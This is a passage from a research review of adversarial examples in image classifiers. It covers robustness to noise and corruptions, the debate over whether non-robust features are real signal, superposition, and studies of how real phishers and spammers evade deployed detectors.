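Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, which seems to contradict the view that robustness comes from making fewer errors. The link with noise also explains this result. Ford and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 adversarial training lowers the error rate on noisy images, which is where the improvement has to appear if their argument is correct.

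Noise also provides a quick check on new defenses. Ford and colleagues tested several defenses that had turned out to depend on gradient masking, including JPEG compression and random resizing, and none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. The test does not use gradients, so masking them cannot conceal errors. However, the check can also reject a defense that works. It would have rejected Mądry's digit reader, which did resist small perturbations.

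### Superficial correlations

Given how often a network misclassifies noisy images, the geometry explains why errors are close to correctly classified images, but not why the network misclassifies noisy images in the first place. In his talk, Gilmer replaced the question of why models have adversarial examples with the question of why they make errors on unfamiliar data, which he left unanswered.

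He and Dan Hendrycks, who had helped create the standard collections of corrupted images, had suggested part of an answer in a 2019 comment on the paper by Ilyas and colleagues. They thought its account of non-robust features was a special case of a problem already familiar from research on distribution shift, which is any difference between the data a model learns from and the data it is used on. Models rely on superficial correlations that hold in the training data, and they fail when something breaks those correlations, such as a small perturbation or bad weather.

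In their main example, which involved no attacker, researchers filtered out everything except the finest detail in ImageNet photographs. The results looked plain grey to people, but networks trained and tested on them still picked the right class out of 1,000 about half the time. Hendrycks and Gilmer wanted the field to build harder and more varied test sets and to stop concentrating on gradient-based perturbations. They also argued that adversarial training does not make networks robust in general, because it only shifts their reliance from one set of superficial patterns to another.

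Engstrom and colleagues, replying for the MIT group, agreed that small ℓp perturbations are a tiny part of what models should withstand, and welcomed the grey images as more evidence that networks learn from patterns people cannot see. They disagreed about errors in noise. Most researchers had regarded these as a flaw that better models would not have, but Engstrom and colleagues suggested that a network might also fail in noise because it relies on patterns that are useful but fragile. The noise results would then be another symptom of what the MIT group had described. They added that they were interested in whether networks use the same features as people, so finding more kinds of useful but incomprehensible features would strengthen their case.

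The reply is persuasive on this point, because Ford's formula relates two distances and would hold whether the network had learned something true about deer or something accidental. The formula gives no reason to expect that a network could learn to recognize real deer from perturbed pictures of cats, as the MIT group's networks did. But the MIT experiments do not show that small perturbations deserve more attention than fog.

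### Whether robustness carries over

If small perturbations and everyday corruptions expose the same weakness, training against one should help with the other. The standard test for corruptions applies 15 kinds, such as noise, blur, fog and loss of contrast, each at five strengths. Ford and colleagues found that both adversarial training and training on noisy images improved the average score on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training helped more with blur, and training on noisy images helped more with noise.

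Both methods made the network much worse in fog and at low contrast. At the most severe contrast setting, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network was 85.7% accurate and the adversarially trained one 55.3%. ImageNet networks showed a similar pattern. The group had no robust ImageNet network to test, so these figures compare ordinary training with training on noisy images, averaged over the five strengths:

| Corruption | Ordinary training | Training on noisy images |
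|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 40.3% | 67.5% |
| Glass blur | 26.4% | 39.4% |
| Pixelation | 42.8% | 51.8% |
| Brightness | 68.6% | 68.8% |
| Fog | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Contrast | 45.2% | 39.0% |

Gilmer attributed the losses to the scale of the patterns that a network uses. Noise and adversarial perturbations mostly disturb fine detail, so training on them makes a network rely more on broad patterns of light and dark, which fog and low contrast disturb. The explanation is incomplete, because training on artificial fog-like noise made a network worse on the benchmark's fog images.

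Networks can also fail on changes that nobody intended to test. One of Ford's networks was 57% accurate when the researchers themselves added the strongest Gaussian noise to the images. Its accuracy was only 10% on the published noisy copies of the same images, which were saved as JPEG files, although people can hardly see the difference.

Corruptions are random, but an attacker can choose the worst version of one. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) therefore turned several corruptions into attacks. For instance, they optimized the direction and brightness of snowflakes and found that light optimized snow did more harm than heavy random snow. Their test uses six attacks that the defender may not train on: fog, snow, wavy noise, warping, changes to a compressed version of the image, and ℓ1 perturbations.

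The score for each attack is relative, and 100 means doing as well as models trained against that very attack. These results are for 100 of ImageNet's classes, with ε measured in colour steps:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Score against ℓ∞ attacks | Average score against the six unfamiliar attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
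| ℓ∞, ε = 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, ε = 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Kang and colleagues concluded that existing defenses offer little robustness to unforeseen attacks. That seems too harsh, since moderate ℓ∞ training tripled the average score and ℓ2 training did better still, with gains against every unforeseen attack except fog. Their more damaging finding is that the usual measure, the ℓ∞ score, can improve while robustness to unforeseen attacks gets worse. Between ε = 4 and ε = 16, the ℓ∞ score rose by 17 points while the score against unforeseen attacks fell by almost 5. Training against ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks together took twice as much computation as ℓ2 training and added only 0.2 points.

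Some of the improvement did not require adversarial training. AugMix, which mixes several randomly altered versions of each training image, raised an ordinary network's score from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved its clean accuracy. Training another network on about a billion images raised its score only from 13.4 to 19.0.

All of these figures come from 2019 and may not describe networks trained with later methods. More recent work still tends to treat the two kinds of robustness separately. *AR2* (2025) presents them as two major types, and aims to improve performance on corrupted images by making a network attend to the same regions as in clean ones. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) tests programs that label every pixel of a scene on both ℓp attacks and common corruptions. *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) reports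 that its adversarially trained networks beat other adversarially trained networks on corrupted CIFAR-10 images at every strength of corruption. That comparison helps in choosing between defenses, but it does not include an ordinary network, so it cannot show whether adversarial training helps on corrupted images.

### What counts as progress

On this view, a model improves when it makes fewer errors on many kinds of data that its developers did not train it on. Gilmer's list of suitable tests includes corrupted images, newly collected photographs, natural photographs that networks often get wrong, and frames from videos. Researchers have to report the results for each kind separately, because an average would have hidden the 30-point loss at low contrast.

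Ford and colleagues thought security researchers should want the same thing. If a model fails on randomly corrupted images, an attacker can use those images in a version of the test-set attack. They asked researchers to report accuracy under distribution shift as well as robust accuracy. Gilmer went further in his talk and said resistance to the nearest error is not a useful measure of robustness.

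His own experiment with the spheres is a good argument against going that far. The network made no errors on 20 million random points, so it would have scored perfectly on an ordinary held-out test. The researchers discovered its errors only by attacking it.

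## Are non-robust features real signal or faults of the model?

In August 2019, the online journal *Distill* published six comments on the paper by Ilyas and colleagues, along with the group's replies. Three of the comments were about the paper's finding that networks learned to classify ordinary photographs after training on perturbed images with seemingly wrong labels. The commenters asked what those networks had learned from, and whether every adversarial example contains it.

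### Traces of visible features

With random labels, a perturbation can also leave a weak trace of a visible feature for a new network to learn. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured how much a network could learn from such traces. He took ten features from a robust linear classifier for CIFAR-10. Because the features were linear, he could prove that they withstood ℓ2 perturbations of up to 0.25. He then trained a new linear classifier using only those features.

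When the training labels were random, this classifier got 23.5% of ordinary test photographs right, compared with 10% for guessing. Goh compared this with a total accuracy of 88%, but that figure appears to be for Restricted ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 network had reached 63.3%, so visible traces could explain more than a third of its accuracy, or about a quarter of its improvement over guessing. Goh considered his figure a weak lower bound, since a deep network might find traces that a linear classifier misses.

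With shifted labels, his classifier got only 6.8% right, worse than guessing. Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly explained most of the 43.7% accuracy on that set. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that his concern was valid and said it was a main reason they created the shifted-label set. The 63.3% result is therefore a poor measure of how much a classifier can learn from non-robust features, and the case for them rests mostly on the 43.7% result.

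### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Nakkiran looked for perturbations that fool one network without containing anything useful to another. He trained a target network f and ten more networks of the same design, each from a different random starting point. To turn a dog into a "plane", he searched for a small perturbation that minimized

$$L(f,x,y_{\text{plane}})+\mathbb E_i\big[L(f_i,x,y_{\text{dog}})\big]$$

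The first term pushes the target network towards "plane", and the second keeps the other ten on "dog". He then tried the results on a newly trained network that had played no part in the search. He also repeated the shifted-label experiment with them. These are his results for an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255:

| | Standard attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the target network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
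| Fools a new network in the same way | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Network trained on the examples gives the true label | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| The same network gives the shifted label | 40.4% | 75.9% |

The network trained on Nakkiran's examples learned the shifted labels and almost nothing else. It gave the true label for 2.5% of test images, about as often as it gave each of the eight labels that were neither the true label nor the shifted one (2.7% on average).

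This result does not prove that his perturbations contain no predictive patterns. The second term rewards changes that make the other networks more confident that the image shows a dog, so it may add faint dog patterns, which a network trained on the shifted labels would associate with the wrong class. But his target network still classified the image as a plane when ten similar networks and a new one did not, so whatever caused the error was specific to that network.

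Nakkiran also invented a task with no fragile patterns in the data. Every image is all black or all white, with slight noise added to each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear rule can tell the two colours apart even if an attacker changes every pixel by 0.9. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 such images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. Changes of 0.01 could then flip its answer on nearly every test image. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust. He attributed the fragility to the very abrupt changes a network has to make in its answer to fit a few mislabelled images among many similar ones.

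Nakkiran also objected to the definition of a non-robust feature. A function could correctly recognize dogs in every real photograph but reverse its answer on slightly altered photographs that never occur naturally. It would count as useful because it predicts the label on real data, and as non-robust because it fails under attack, even though nothing in the data is fragile. He argued that any robust feature has a non-robust version like this, so one can't learn anything about the data from the definition.

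Engstrom and colleagues agreed that adversarial examples can be bugs, and cited earlier proofs that vulnerability can come from overfitting or too few training examples. They added that they had not meant to call the dataset the only cause, since perhaps only some network designs can learn the fragile patterns.

They also answered Nakkiran's suggestion that the standard attack leaks patterns from the target class into the image, for instance by making a dog picture bluer because planes usually appear against the sky. They argued that if the leak were small, a network trained on shifted labels would still rely mainly on the visible animal, but theirs had relied more on the faint patterns. Nakkiran's results complicate this reply. In his ℓ∞ version of their experiment, the network gave the shifted label more often than the true one (40.4% against 23.7%), which means it relied more on the visible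 content. In his ℓ2 version, it relied slightly more on the faint patterns, giving the true label 33.2% of the time and the shifted label 27.3%. The network learned something from the patterns in both cases, but which kind of evidence dominates depends on the attack and the network.

Nakkiran also pointed out that the patterns behind the original result could help an attacker who can tamper with training data. If the attacker perturbed every training image towards the next class and left the labels correct, the trained network should shift its answers on ordinary photographs by one class, calling cats birds, for example. From the published figures, he calculated that this would happen 43.7% of the time.

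### Learning from a network's mistakes

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, removed the perturbations. He trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes, reaching 63.1% test accuracy. He then had it label all 50,000 training images and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained only on these unaltered images, with the first network's wrong labels, reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test set.

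He interpreted this as distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another from its outputs. The wrong labels contain information about the network that produced them. In a more extreme example, he trained a network to classify handwritten digits with 99.1% accuracy, then had it label photographs of clothing, so a dress might be labeled an 8. A second network trained on the clothing photographs and these wrong labels then classified 91% of real digits correctly. The results with perturbed images might therefore show only that a second network can copy the first.

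Engstrom and colleagues replied that this kind of copying was what they had hypothesized. Their experiments had worked across different network designs, so the second network could not have copied the first one's parameters. It could only have learned the features the first network used, and it would have done badly on real photographs if those features were not useful. For example, a half-trained network that associates green backgrounds with frogs will classify a horse on grass as a frog. Another network can learn from that mistake that green suggests frogs, which is often true.

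They also used Nakkiran's examples to argue that the labels a network produces are not always enough to copy it. Nearly all the labels in his dataset matched his target network's predictions, but a network trained on that dataset learned nothing useful about real images.

Given this exchange, I think the shifted-label experiment shows only that perturbations transmit something useful that the first network had learned. The perturbed cat may not contain the pattern found in real deer, just as a dress does not contain the shape of an 8.

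### Small parts of visible things

Fragile patterns may be related to what people see. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon considered two kinds of pattern that a network might use. The first are statistical quirks of the dataset that have nothing to do with the animal in the image. The second are tiny pieces of visible things, such as a cat's whiskers, that look meaningless in isolation and are easy to alter. They called the second kind entangled with robust features.

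To test whether robust and non-robust features are entangled, they trained a network on perturbed images with shifted labels, so that only non-robust features pointed to the true class. They then tested it on images filtered through a robust network, in which only robust features should predict the class. If the two were unrelated, the network should have done worse than chance, because it had learned to associate robust features with the wrong labels.

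On CIFAR-10, the classifier got between 11.1% and 14.3% right, depending on how robust the filtering network was, compared with 10% expected from guessing. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, it got between 21.8% and 24.4% right, about twice the 11.1% expected from guessing. The CIFAR-10 effect is small, though the visible features counteracted it. The ImageNet result is better evidence that at least some fragile patterns are parts of recognizable ones.

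The idea also led to the prediction that adversarial examples built on robust networks would fool other networks more often than those built on ordinary ones, and the researchers confirmed it. The reasoning was that an attack on a robust network has to disturb the larger patterns, and should also disturb the small ones entangled with them.

### Whether other learning methods can use them

All of these experiments tested whether a pattern helps a network predict labels. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that this test is too easy, since even a meaningless mark predicts the label if someone adds it to every picture of one class. They proposed that a real feature should also be useful to networks that learn without labels.

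They tried three such methods. Contrastive learning trains a network to recognize two altered versions of the same image as a pair, masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion training teaches it to remove noise. The researchers trained each network on images that contained only the robust or only the non-robust features extracted from a network trained with labels. They then added a linear classifier and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieved with the original images.

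On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio under any method was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust features. Similarly, in the reverse test, images built from the non-robust features of a contrastive network gave 60.0% accuracy under contrastive learning but only 18.7% under ordinary training with labels. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one learning method.

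Attacks also transferred poorly between methods, though some transferred partially. An attack designed to disrupt contrastive learning lowered a classifier's accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%, but a simplified version lowered it to 33.2%. An attack aimed directly at classification lowered it to 0.8%.

The evidence does not justify the conclusion that non-robust features are not real. Training a network without labels does little to make it learn a faint pattern that contributes almost nothing to filling in a patch or matching two images, so its failure to learn the pattern does not show that the pattern is uninformative. The comparison with an added mark is also imperfect, because nobody added the patterns to the ordinary photographs on which Ilyas and colleagues tested their networks. Li and colleagues have shown that non-robust features are much less general than robust ones, but Ilyas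 and colleagues had not denied this.

A pattern can also be useful on average but misleading in particular cases. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unmodified test images on which robust networks do better than ordinary ones and attributes the ordinary networks' errors to non-robust features. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports that the patterns also occur outside everyday photographs.

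The philosopher Cameron Buckner suggested in 2020 that the choice between signal and fault might be too simple. Some of these features may be artefacts, produced by the way a network processes real data. A lens flare, for example, is produced by the camera's lens, but someone who understands lenses can use it to work out where the sun was. Scientists might learn to use some of a network's artefacts in the same way, once they know how they arise and when they can be trusted. If he is right, a feature's predictive success alone does not show whether it is a property of the world or a product of the network.

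### Faults that different networks share

One possible source of such artefacts is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Each feature has a direction in the space of the network's internal values. These directions can't all be at right angles, so activating one feature slightly activates others. This rarely matters on ordinary inputs, because only a few features are active at once.

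An attacker can make the small overlaps add up. Suppose that 400 features share 100 dimensions, and each overlaps with the "deer" direction by 0.1, some positively and some negatively. If the attacker changes each feature by 0.01 in whichever direction raises the network's reading for "deer", the total change to the features has an ℓ2 size of 0.2, and the reading rises by 400 × 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.4. Changing only the deer feature by 0.2 would raise the reading by 0.2, half as much.

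In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues studied the link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability in small artificial networks. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and closely followed the number of features per dimension. They hesitated to say how much superposition explains in practice, since other theories account for adversarial examples without it.

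Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argued that superposition might be the main cause of adversarial vulnerability. They trained 30 networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. When fewer features were active at a time, the networks represented more of them and generally became more vulnerable. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension. However, vulnerability dipped when the networks arranged features in opposite pairs, and adversarially trained networks were often more robust than expected from their amount of superposition.

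Nobody can yet set the amount of superposition in a full-sized image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis could test only whether robustness affects superposition, not the reverse. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to describe another network's internal values as a combination of a few active features. These descriptions were more accurate for robust classifiers than for ordinary ones, which they took as a sign of less superposition. In the last stage of an image classifier, a strong attack also raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351.

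They could think of no other explanation for the more accurate descriptions, but the account by Ilyas and colleagues offers one. If adversarial training makes a network discard fragile patterns, it leaves fewer features to describe. Less superposition would then result from the change that made the network robust, rather than cause it. Superposition is also difficult to measure reliably. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports that a measure based on sparse autoencoders worked well on small networks with known features but became less reliable under some training settings.

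*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) uses a task where the correct answer can be calculated after any perturbation. Each input is a list of numbers that count as evidence for different classes, and the correct class is the one with the largest total. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples, because any change that altered its answer also altered the correct one. With fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded, and robustness fell steadily as the researchers added classes.

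They also derived the best attack from the network's weights, and it closely matched the attack that projected gradient descent found, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 would mean the same direction). This is weaker evidence, since the formula gives the best attack on any linear network of this form, with or without superposition. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) also cautions that an attack formula alone does not establish that superposition causes the vulnerability.

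The researchers also tested whether attacks transferred between networks. When the input features were independent, networks trained from different starting points arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. The rate rose to 33% when some features occurred together in pairs. When all the features were correlated, the networks arranged them in nearly the same way, and 98% of attacks transferred. No successful attack in this task changed the correct class, so the errors were faults of the networks, yet networks with similar training data shared them. Transfer alone therefore does not show that a perturbation works by adding real evidence for the wrong class.

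In image classifiers, the effect depended on how many dimensions the network had for representing the classes. Stevinson and colleagues measured how well the overlaps between class directions predicted the side effects of an attack, such as a push towards "ship" when the aim was to make the network classify a truck as a car. With two dimensions for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the correlation was 0.89, but that network's accuracy on clean images was only 58.7%. With ten dimensions, the correlation was 0.16, and attacks still succeeded. The researchers concluded that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

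Superposition also does not yet explain the shifted-label experiment. Gorton and Lewis suggested that perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful circuits, from which another network can learn, but they did not test this.

### Counting the two kinds

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, tried to measure how often attacks use each weakness. For every network they attacked, they trained four copies from different starting points. They measured how much the copies' average output changed from the original image to the adversarial one, and divided this by the typical difference between their outputs for real images of the two classes. A score near 0 means the adversarial image fooled only the attacked network, which the researchers called an adversarial bug. A score of 1 means the copies' output changed as much as it typically does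 between real images of, say, a cat and a deer.

They checked the distinction by randomly flipping, cropping, rotating and recolouring adversarial images. Images from a standard attack kept the attacker's label 95.1% of the time, while those built by Nakkiran's method kept it only 3.9% of the time and went back to the correct label 85.7% of the time. They also repeated the relabelling experiments. A new network trained on standard adversarial examples correctly classified 62.0% of real test images when the training labels were random and 33.4% when they were shifted. Training on Nakkiran's kind gave 11.3% and 7.8%.

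Next, they counted the bugs among the successful examples from a standard attack on CIFAR-10. The table gives the share with a score below 0.10:

| ℓ∞ limit | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | not reported |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | not reported |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | not reported | not reported | 24.5% |
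| 32/255 | not reported | not reported | 3.5% |

Sharpness-aware training looks for parameters that still work well after small changes to them. It raised accuracy under the weakest attack from 66.5% to 79.1%, apparently by removing bugs, but it did not make the features harder to manipulate. Manipulating them took an average ℓ2 perturbation of 0.38 with or without sharpness-aware training, and 1.61 after adversarial training. This is good evidence that bugs and manipulable features are distinct weaknesses, since sharpness-aware training reduced the first but not the second.

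The scores also suggest why networks trained on "robust" images are less robust than the network that filtered them. In Crawford's replication, such a network was 42.2% accurate at 3/255 but only 2.0% accurate at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network that did the filtering. Li and colleagues had attributed this kind of gap partly to weaknesses in the model that filtering the data cannot remove. But at 8/255, only 9.6% of the successful attacks on Crawford's network scored below 0.10. Crawford and colleagues concluded that the network had relearned fragile features from the filtered images, as one might expect if robust patterns are partly made of fragile ones.

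The table doesn't show how many bugs exist. At 8/255, the standard attack on an ordinary network hardly ever used one, but Nakkiran's attack fooled its target 98.6% of the time at the same limit with examples that did not transfer, so bugs were available for almost every image. The score also relies on agreement between similar networks, so a shared fault of the kind Stevinson's group produced could count as a real feature.

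### What would settle the share

Some adversarial examples use predictive signal, a finding that has held up in three groups' versions of the shifted-label experiment. Not all of them do, as Nakkiran's examples show and Engstrom and colleagues accepted. Most examples from standard attacks on ordinary networks plausibly use such signal at the usual ε of 8/255, but this depends on whether Crawford's score measures signal.

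Researchers could test this by taking examples from a single standard attack, sorting them by score into groups of equal size, and training new networks on each group with shifted labels. If the score measures signal, accuracy on real photographs should rise steadily from the lowest-scoring group to the highest. If networks trained on high-scoring examples do no better than chance on real photographs, that would point to shared faults.

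A stronger test would add faint patterns of known predictive value to real photographs before training. Some patterns would match the label in about 60% of images, and others would be unrelated to it. Researchers could then attack the trained networks and measure how much of each perturbation follows the informative patterns. Repeating this with networks of different widths would show how much superposition contributes. Researchers would have to report a separate figure for each attack and each ε, because the share of bugs in Crawford's ordinary network fell from 64.3% to 0.2% as ε rose from 1/255 to 8/255.

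## Do real attackers use small perturbations?

In July 2022, researchers and people from industry met at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany to discuss the security of machine learning. Some of the people from industry kept saying that "real attackers guess". Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) looked for evidence to test this claim in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI systems, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients.

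Whether attackers use small perturbations is a separate question from whether they compute gradients. An attacker can find a faint perturbation by trial and error, without computing a gradient. Gradients can also be used to design something conspicuous, such as the patterned glasses that Sharif and colleagues made to fool face recognition. Most of the evidence about deployed systems is relevant to both questions but isn't enough to fully answer either.

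### A month of phishing pages

A phishing page imitates a company's website to steal passwords. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes how some security companies now use machine learning to check whether a page looks like a well-known brand's website. If it does but its address belongs to someone else, it is probably a fake. The phisher therefore wants a page that people recognize as the brand's but the detector does not, which makes phishing a good place to look for adversarial examples.

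A security company gave Apruzzese and colleagues data from a detector of this kind that it had in use. In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 phishing pages, and experts had to sort them by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers then looked at a small subset of the rest, and two of them tried to infer how the phisher had avoided detection. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, reprinted the counts for 100 pages:

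| Apparent tactic | Pages |
|---|---|
| Style of the company name | 25 |
| Blurry logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No visual logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Multiple forms or images | 10 |
| Background pattern | 8 |
| Disguised "log in" text | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147 because some pages combined several tactics. All of these changes take little effort, most are plainly visible, and phishers have known such tricks for decades.

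The table is good evidence that simple tricks cause trouble for a modern detector, but much weaker evidence that nobody uses subtle ones. Yuan and colleagues pointed out that only the phishers could confirm their intent, and that outsiders could not query the company's detector to check which change had mattered. Someone looking at screenshots will also find visible tactics and miss faint ones. If a blurred logo also contained a calculated perturbation, the researchers would have recorded it only as blurred.

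The sample may also leave out the most successful evasions. Yuan and colleagues called the 9,000 pages false negatives, meaning phishing pages that the detector classified as harmless. Apruzzese's slides describe them instead as pages close to the decision boundary, which the company sent to its experts. If the slides are right, the sample excludes every page that the detector passed with high confidence. Biggio and colleagues argued in 2013 that a sensible attacker aims for such confident errors.

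Later data reduce this worry somewhat. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness* (2024) tested detection systems on more than 450,000 real phishing sites and examined 6,000 failures by hand. It also found relatively simple strategies, such as removing the logo, which defeats any detector that identifies a brand by its logo.

In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues collected ten months of messages that had passed every security filter at five companies before recipients reported them. To study these messages, they had to build a system that could overcome cloaking, in which a website shows the scam to likely victims and a harmless page to automatic scanners. A phisher who uses cloaking doesn't need to perturb anything, because the classifier never receives the page that the victim sees.

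### What a visible change costs the attacker

A phishing page has to get past the software and then fool a person, so a clumsy change may mean fewer people fall for it. Yuan and colleagues tested this on 470 people in the United States. Half judged real company pages mixed with ordinary phishing pages, and the other half judged real company pages mixed with phishing pages altered to evade detectors. Some of the altered pages came from Apruzzese's set of 100, and the researchers made the rest to evade a detector they had trained on features of a page's code.

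Participants failed to recognize 49% of the ordinary phishing pages and 37% of the real evasive ones. If the gap held outside the study, a phisher who could evade the detector without making the page look odd would fool about a third more of the people who saw it. This is the best evidence that real phishers would benefit from subtler changes.

The size of the benefit is uncertain. The evasive pages imitated 8 brands and the ordinary ones imitated 15, so differences between the brands may explain part of the gap. The researchers also told participants to look for phishing, which presumably made them more careful than they would be at home.

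A change can be subtle in this sense without being small in an ℓp norm. A new background image alters a large part of the screen, so an ℓp limit that allowed typos, which alter only a few letters, would have forbidden it. Yet participants recognized 85% of the researchers' pages with added typos as phishing and only 50% of those with a new background, about the same as for ordinary phishing. Of the 89 comments the researchers analysed on pages with altered backgrounds, only 3 mentioned the background.

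### The system around the model

Facebook's spam detector, another of Apruzzese's case studies, is a less direct target for attackers than a phishing detector. It has four layers that combine machine learning with other methods. The first layers are meant to stop attacks at scale, including those that depend on many queries. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. Facebook's response draws on several layers and comes after a delay, so spammers learn little from it and may not know that a model was involved. A perturbation calculated against the model in the last layer would help only a spammer whose message had already passed the earlier layers.

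In the third case study, a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector they could only query, using as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries but were the last to submit, while the third-place team used 608 and was the first. Both teams relied entirely on their knowledge of phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that the number of queries, researchers' usual measure of the effort an attack takes, leaves out the attacker's time.

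They also reviewed the 1,549 papers that the four leading computer security conferences accepted from 2019 to 2021. They classed 88 as adversarial machine learning, and 78 of those considered only deep learning. Three papers gave a cost in money, and none counted people's time. The researchers stressed that the individual findings were still significant, and that academics have difficulty getting access to a real system or building a realistic imitation.

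One remark they reproduced complicates the idea that calculated attacks are too expensive. It suggests that the expensive part for a criminal is building a tool that produces many different attacks without an obvious signature, rather than finding an adversarial example. If this is right, a ready-made tool could change attackers' behaviour quickly.

In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), Evtimov, Cui and colleagues drew on full access that Microsoft had given them to deployed systems with millions of users. They agreed with Gilmer and colleagues that small perturbations are not a significant concern for such systems. Most of the relevant attackers cannot control the exact pixels that reach the model, and those who can could replace the whole image. The team found simpler attacks more likely and just as hard to stop.

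Many of the weaknesses they found came from the ordinary code that combined several models' outputs. In some cases, one model failed to reject an invalid input and passed its answer to the next, which then behaved unpredictably. Making each model more accurate would not have fixed this. The attacks seldom worked on the first attempt, even though the team knew every component and parameter, so they recommended that a system stop answering after several suspicious inputs. In video, physical adversarial objects often fooled the model in some frames but not others, and a system could treat that inconsistency as a warning. The team carried out these attacks themselves, so the results are better evidence of what would work than of what criminals had tried.

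Researchers who study network intrusion have repeated the claim about gradients. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) and *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) both cite Apruzzese's failure to find an attacker who uses gradients, so they don't independently confirm it. For networks specifically, the 2026 paper adds that intruders cannot see a deployed model's gradients, that detection systems are not built to answer outsiders' queries, and that the measured features of network traffic depend on one another, so an attacker can't adjust them freely.

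Gradients may also matter less than the slogan suggests. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attack that uses gradients to choose which parts of a file to change. Its authors accepted that real attackers might not use gradients, but expected them to follow much the same strategy by trying random changes and keeping the best. Such an attacker would probably need more attempts, but the detector would face the same kind of input. A company that dismisses gradient attacks as academic may therefore be vulnerable to trial and error.

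### What practitioners worry about

In 2020, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues published interviews with 28 organizations in 11 industries. According to Yuan and colleagues, only 5 of the 28 had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. Only 6 were ready to assign staff to building robust models. *Ares* (Ahmed, Vaishnavi and colleagues, 2022) quotes the comment that the subject "looks futuristic". *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (Anderson, 2021) contrasts the more than 2,300 papers that researchers had written on the subject in six years with a survey in which almost 90% of organizations said they were not equipped to protect their models.

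In a later, larger survey, Kathrin Grosse and colleagues questioned 139 practitioners. When asked about securing their models, some replied, "Why do so?" A survey of 271 practitioners, published in 2024, compared the six most studied attacks with the way companies use AI. All six were possible in practice, but researchers often assumed access to information that real attackers could rarely get.

Appel (2025) reviewed this literature in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* and also found that most attack research concerns evasion, which includes adversarial examples, while practitioners worry most about poisoned training data and stolen models. Appel cites a study in which almost two thirds of practitioners rated security as important or very important, but 24% had not heard of any of the common attacks the study mentioned.

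These surveys measure knowledge and concern, which are poor evidence of how often attacks happen. People who have never heard of evasion are unlikely to look for it or report it, so their lack of concern could reflect ignorance as easily as safety. That lack of concern does help explain why companies seldom buy the defenses that researchers offer.

Another reason is that practitioners are unwilling to give up accuracy for robustness, as Ahmed and colleagues observed. When they trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 adversarially, its clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 83.7%, while its accuracy under attack rose from 1.5% to 51.1%. Goodfellow calculated that the robust network makes fewer errors overall only if attackers supply more than about 17% of the inputs. A company that has never recorded such an attack has little reason to think its share is near 17%, though adversarial training could still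 be worthwhile if a single successful attack would do far more damage than an ordinary mistake.

### People who need the change to be invisible

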